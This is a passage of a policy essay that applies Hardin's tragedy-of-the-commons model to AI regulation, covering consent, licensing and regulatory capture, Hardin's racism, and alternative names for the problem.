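One firm's restraint can also help bring about a common rule, a possibility Hardin neglected. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a law that would bind its competitors too, and Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for a longer one. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed their own limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But they had independent reasons to do so after the September incident, so this does not prove that Anthropic's example spread.

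### Who would consent to limits on AI

Hardin wanted coercion that a majority of "the people affected" had agreed to. Nearly all the people whose births he wanted to restrict were ordinary adults. With AI, the owners and staff of a few companies would have to obey the restrictions, while everyone is exposed to a catastrophe.

The result could therefore depend on who gets to vote. If each of the six companies that signed the accord had one vote, four that were behind could vote to hold back the two in front, and the public would have no say. If American voters decided, they could easily outvote the companies, but a catastrophe would also affect people in other countries, who would have no vote. A worldwide vote would fit Hardin's formula best, though no government could hold one or enforce the result.

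A slowdown would also affect people who would gain from faster progress. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. With a long slowdown, more people could die before a cure is found, and nobody can identify them in advance and ask for their consent.

Coercing a company is still a much smaller intrusion than coercing parents. Governments already forbid drug makers to sell untested medicines, and few people consider this an attack on personal freedom. Amodei wants mandatory testing of frontier models by government agencies or organisations they license. He would also let the government use a defined procedure to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects officials' judgments under such a rule to be disputed, because the science of measuring these risks is immature, but he prefers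 that to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The US government has so far been reluctant to take that route. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies and the president agreed to the accord, but the people exposed to the risk took no direct part in it.

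Consent is hardest to obtain between countries. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold back Chinese developers. He argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". There may be good reasons for this policy, but like Hardin's lifeboat, it is not mutual coercion, because the people it restrains have not agreed to it. Lifland would pause American research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. That would be closer to the mutual coercion Hardin proposed in 1968.

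### Whether licences would protect the leading firms

A limit on a shared resource usually benefits those who already use it. When the nine owners in the pasture example agree on a total of 40 animals, their joint profit rises from 576 to 1,600. That gain gives them a reason to support the limit even if the pasture was never at risk of overgrazing, but they keep it only if they can stop a tenth owner from joining.

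AI companies could have the same motive. If they agree among themselves to slow down, they may also be agreeing to restrict competition, which American antitrust law generally forbids. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), an anonymous blog post, alleges that Amodei's September proposal had the "grim goal" of restricting open-weight models and getting the leading labs an antitrust waiver. The post offers no evidence about his motives, but the worry about incentives is reasonable because an agreement made for safety could look much like a profitable cartel to outsiders.

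Paperwork can keep out small rivals too. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests and staff. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. New York's revenue threshold avoids this by exempting small developers. But a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would also be exempt.

Which companies a rule favours depends more on its design than on whether people call it a licence. A requirement to get permission before entering the market favours companies that are already there. A waiting period on the most capable new models hurts the leader most, since followers can catch up while it waits. If the government capped the total computing power for AI research and divided it according to past use, it would give the leaders something valuable, much as Parliament gave enclosed land to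 people who already owned common rights. It could auction the shares instead, one of the methods Hardin listed for the national parks, but the richest companies would probably win most of them.

Amodei's later proposals also include some protection against regulatory capture. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Neither proposal would stop a licensing system from favouring large firms, but each makes it harder for those firms to obtain one lenient federal rule and rely on it for protection.

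### Whether Hardin's racism discredits the model

Dismissing the herdsman's calculation because Hardin held racist views would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Readers can check the calculation themselves, and Gordon reached a better version in 1954 with none of Hardin's eugenics. A catastrophe that one company causes and everybody suffers would be a shared danger no matter who first described that kind of danger.

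Hardin made a convenient version of this argument in 1998, when he complained about critics who indulged in name-calling. The true friends of science, he wrote, were those who focused on "the underlying nature of things" and ignored personalities. This is good advice for a calculation that readers can check. It works less well for the parts of his case that they had to take on trust, because a writer's prejudices are relevant to whether he should be believed. Those parts include his forecasts about poor countries and his suspicion that some groups were having large families to gain power.

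Hardin's politics are also relevant to what he left out. His herdsmen have no rules and nobody consults them, and outsiders appear in his later work mainly as a threat to the people already aboard the lifeboat. A writer with other politics might have made the same omissions, and economists sometimes did. Still, knowing Hardin's politics helps readers see where to look for missing premises.

Hardin's politics are most relevant to AI debates when people argue about who deserves to control the technology. Hardin thought property and power should go to people who were biologically fit to hold them. Amodei uses an entirely different basis when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, because he is judging governments by how they treat people. But his claim does not follow from the pasture model any more than Hardin's did. It needs its own evidence about what each government would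 do with powerful AI and how far others could restrain that government.

Whether or not they think the model is correct, writers can also decide not to honour Hardin by putting his name on it, out of respect for the people he ranked and wanted to exclude.

### What to call the problem

The great advantage of "tragedy of the commons" is that most educated readers recognise it. But they also tend to take it to mean that ruin is certain and that the remedy is either a strong government or private ownership. A writer who uses the phrase about AI should say at once what the shared resource is. If the writer cannot name one, the phrase is probably wrong.

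Calling the commons "unmanaged" follows Hardin's own correction and directs attention to the missing rules. The word suits an international race better than AI development within the United States, which has some rules. But the metaphor still fits poorly, because competitors in a race are trying to finish first, while Hardin's herders are overusing a shared pasture.

Crediting Lloyd or Gordon would be more historically accurate and would separate the idea from Hardin's politics, but neither is an ideal substitute. Lloyd's crowded common describes a sudden catastrophe poorly, and Gordon's theory fits a market where AI companies' spending uses up their returns better than one where they endanger the public.

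The term "collective-action problem" doesn't imply ruin or any particular remedy. It covers both the prisoner's dilemma and LaCroix and Mohseni's case, where cooperating is the better choice if enough others cooperate. But the term is vague. It applies equally to litter in a park and to nuclear war, and few readers will picture anything when they hear it.

"Arms race" is the most accurate name for the contest to build the most capable AI first. But it may encourage governments to treat a competitor as an enemy and to overlook everyone else at risk. Writers can limit that danger by naming the competitors and the people at risk, and by remembering that the superpowers signed treaties limiting their weapons. "Unmanaged commons" is better kept for harms such as the loss of public trust in online information.
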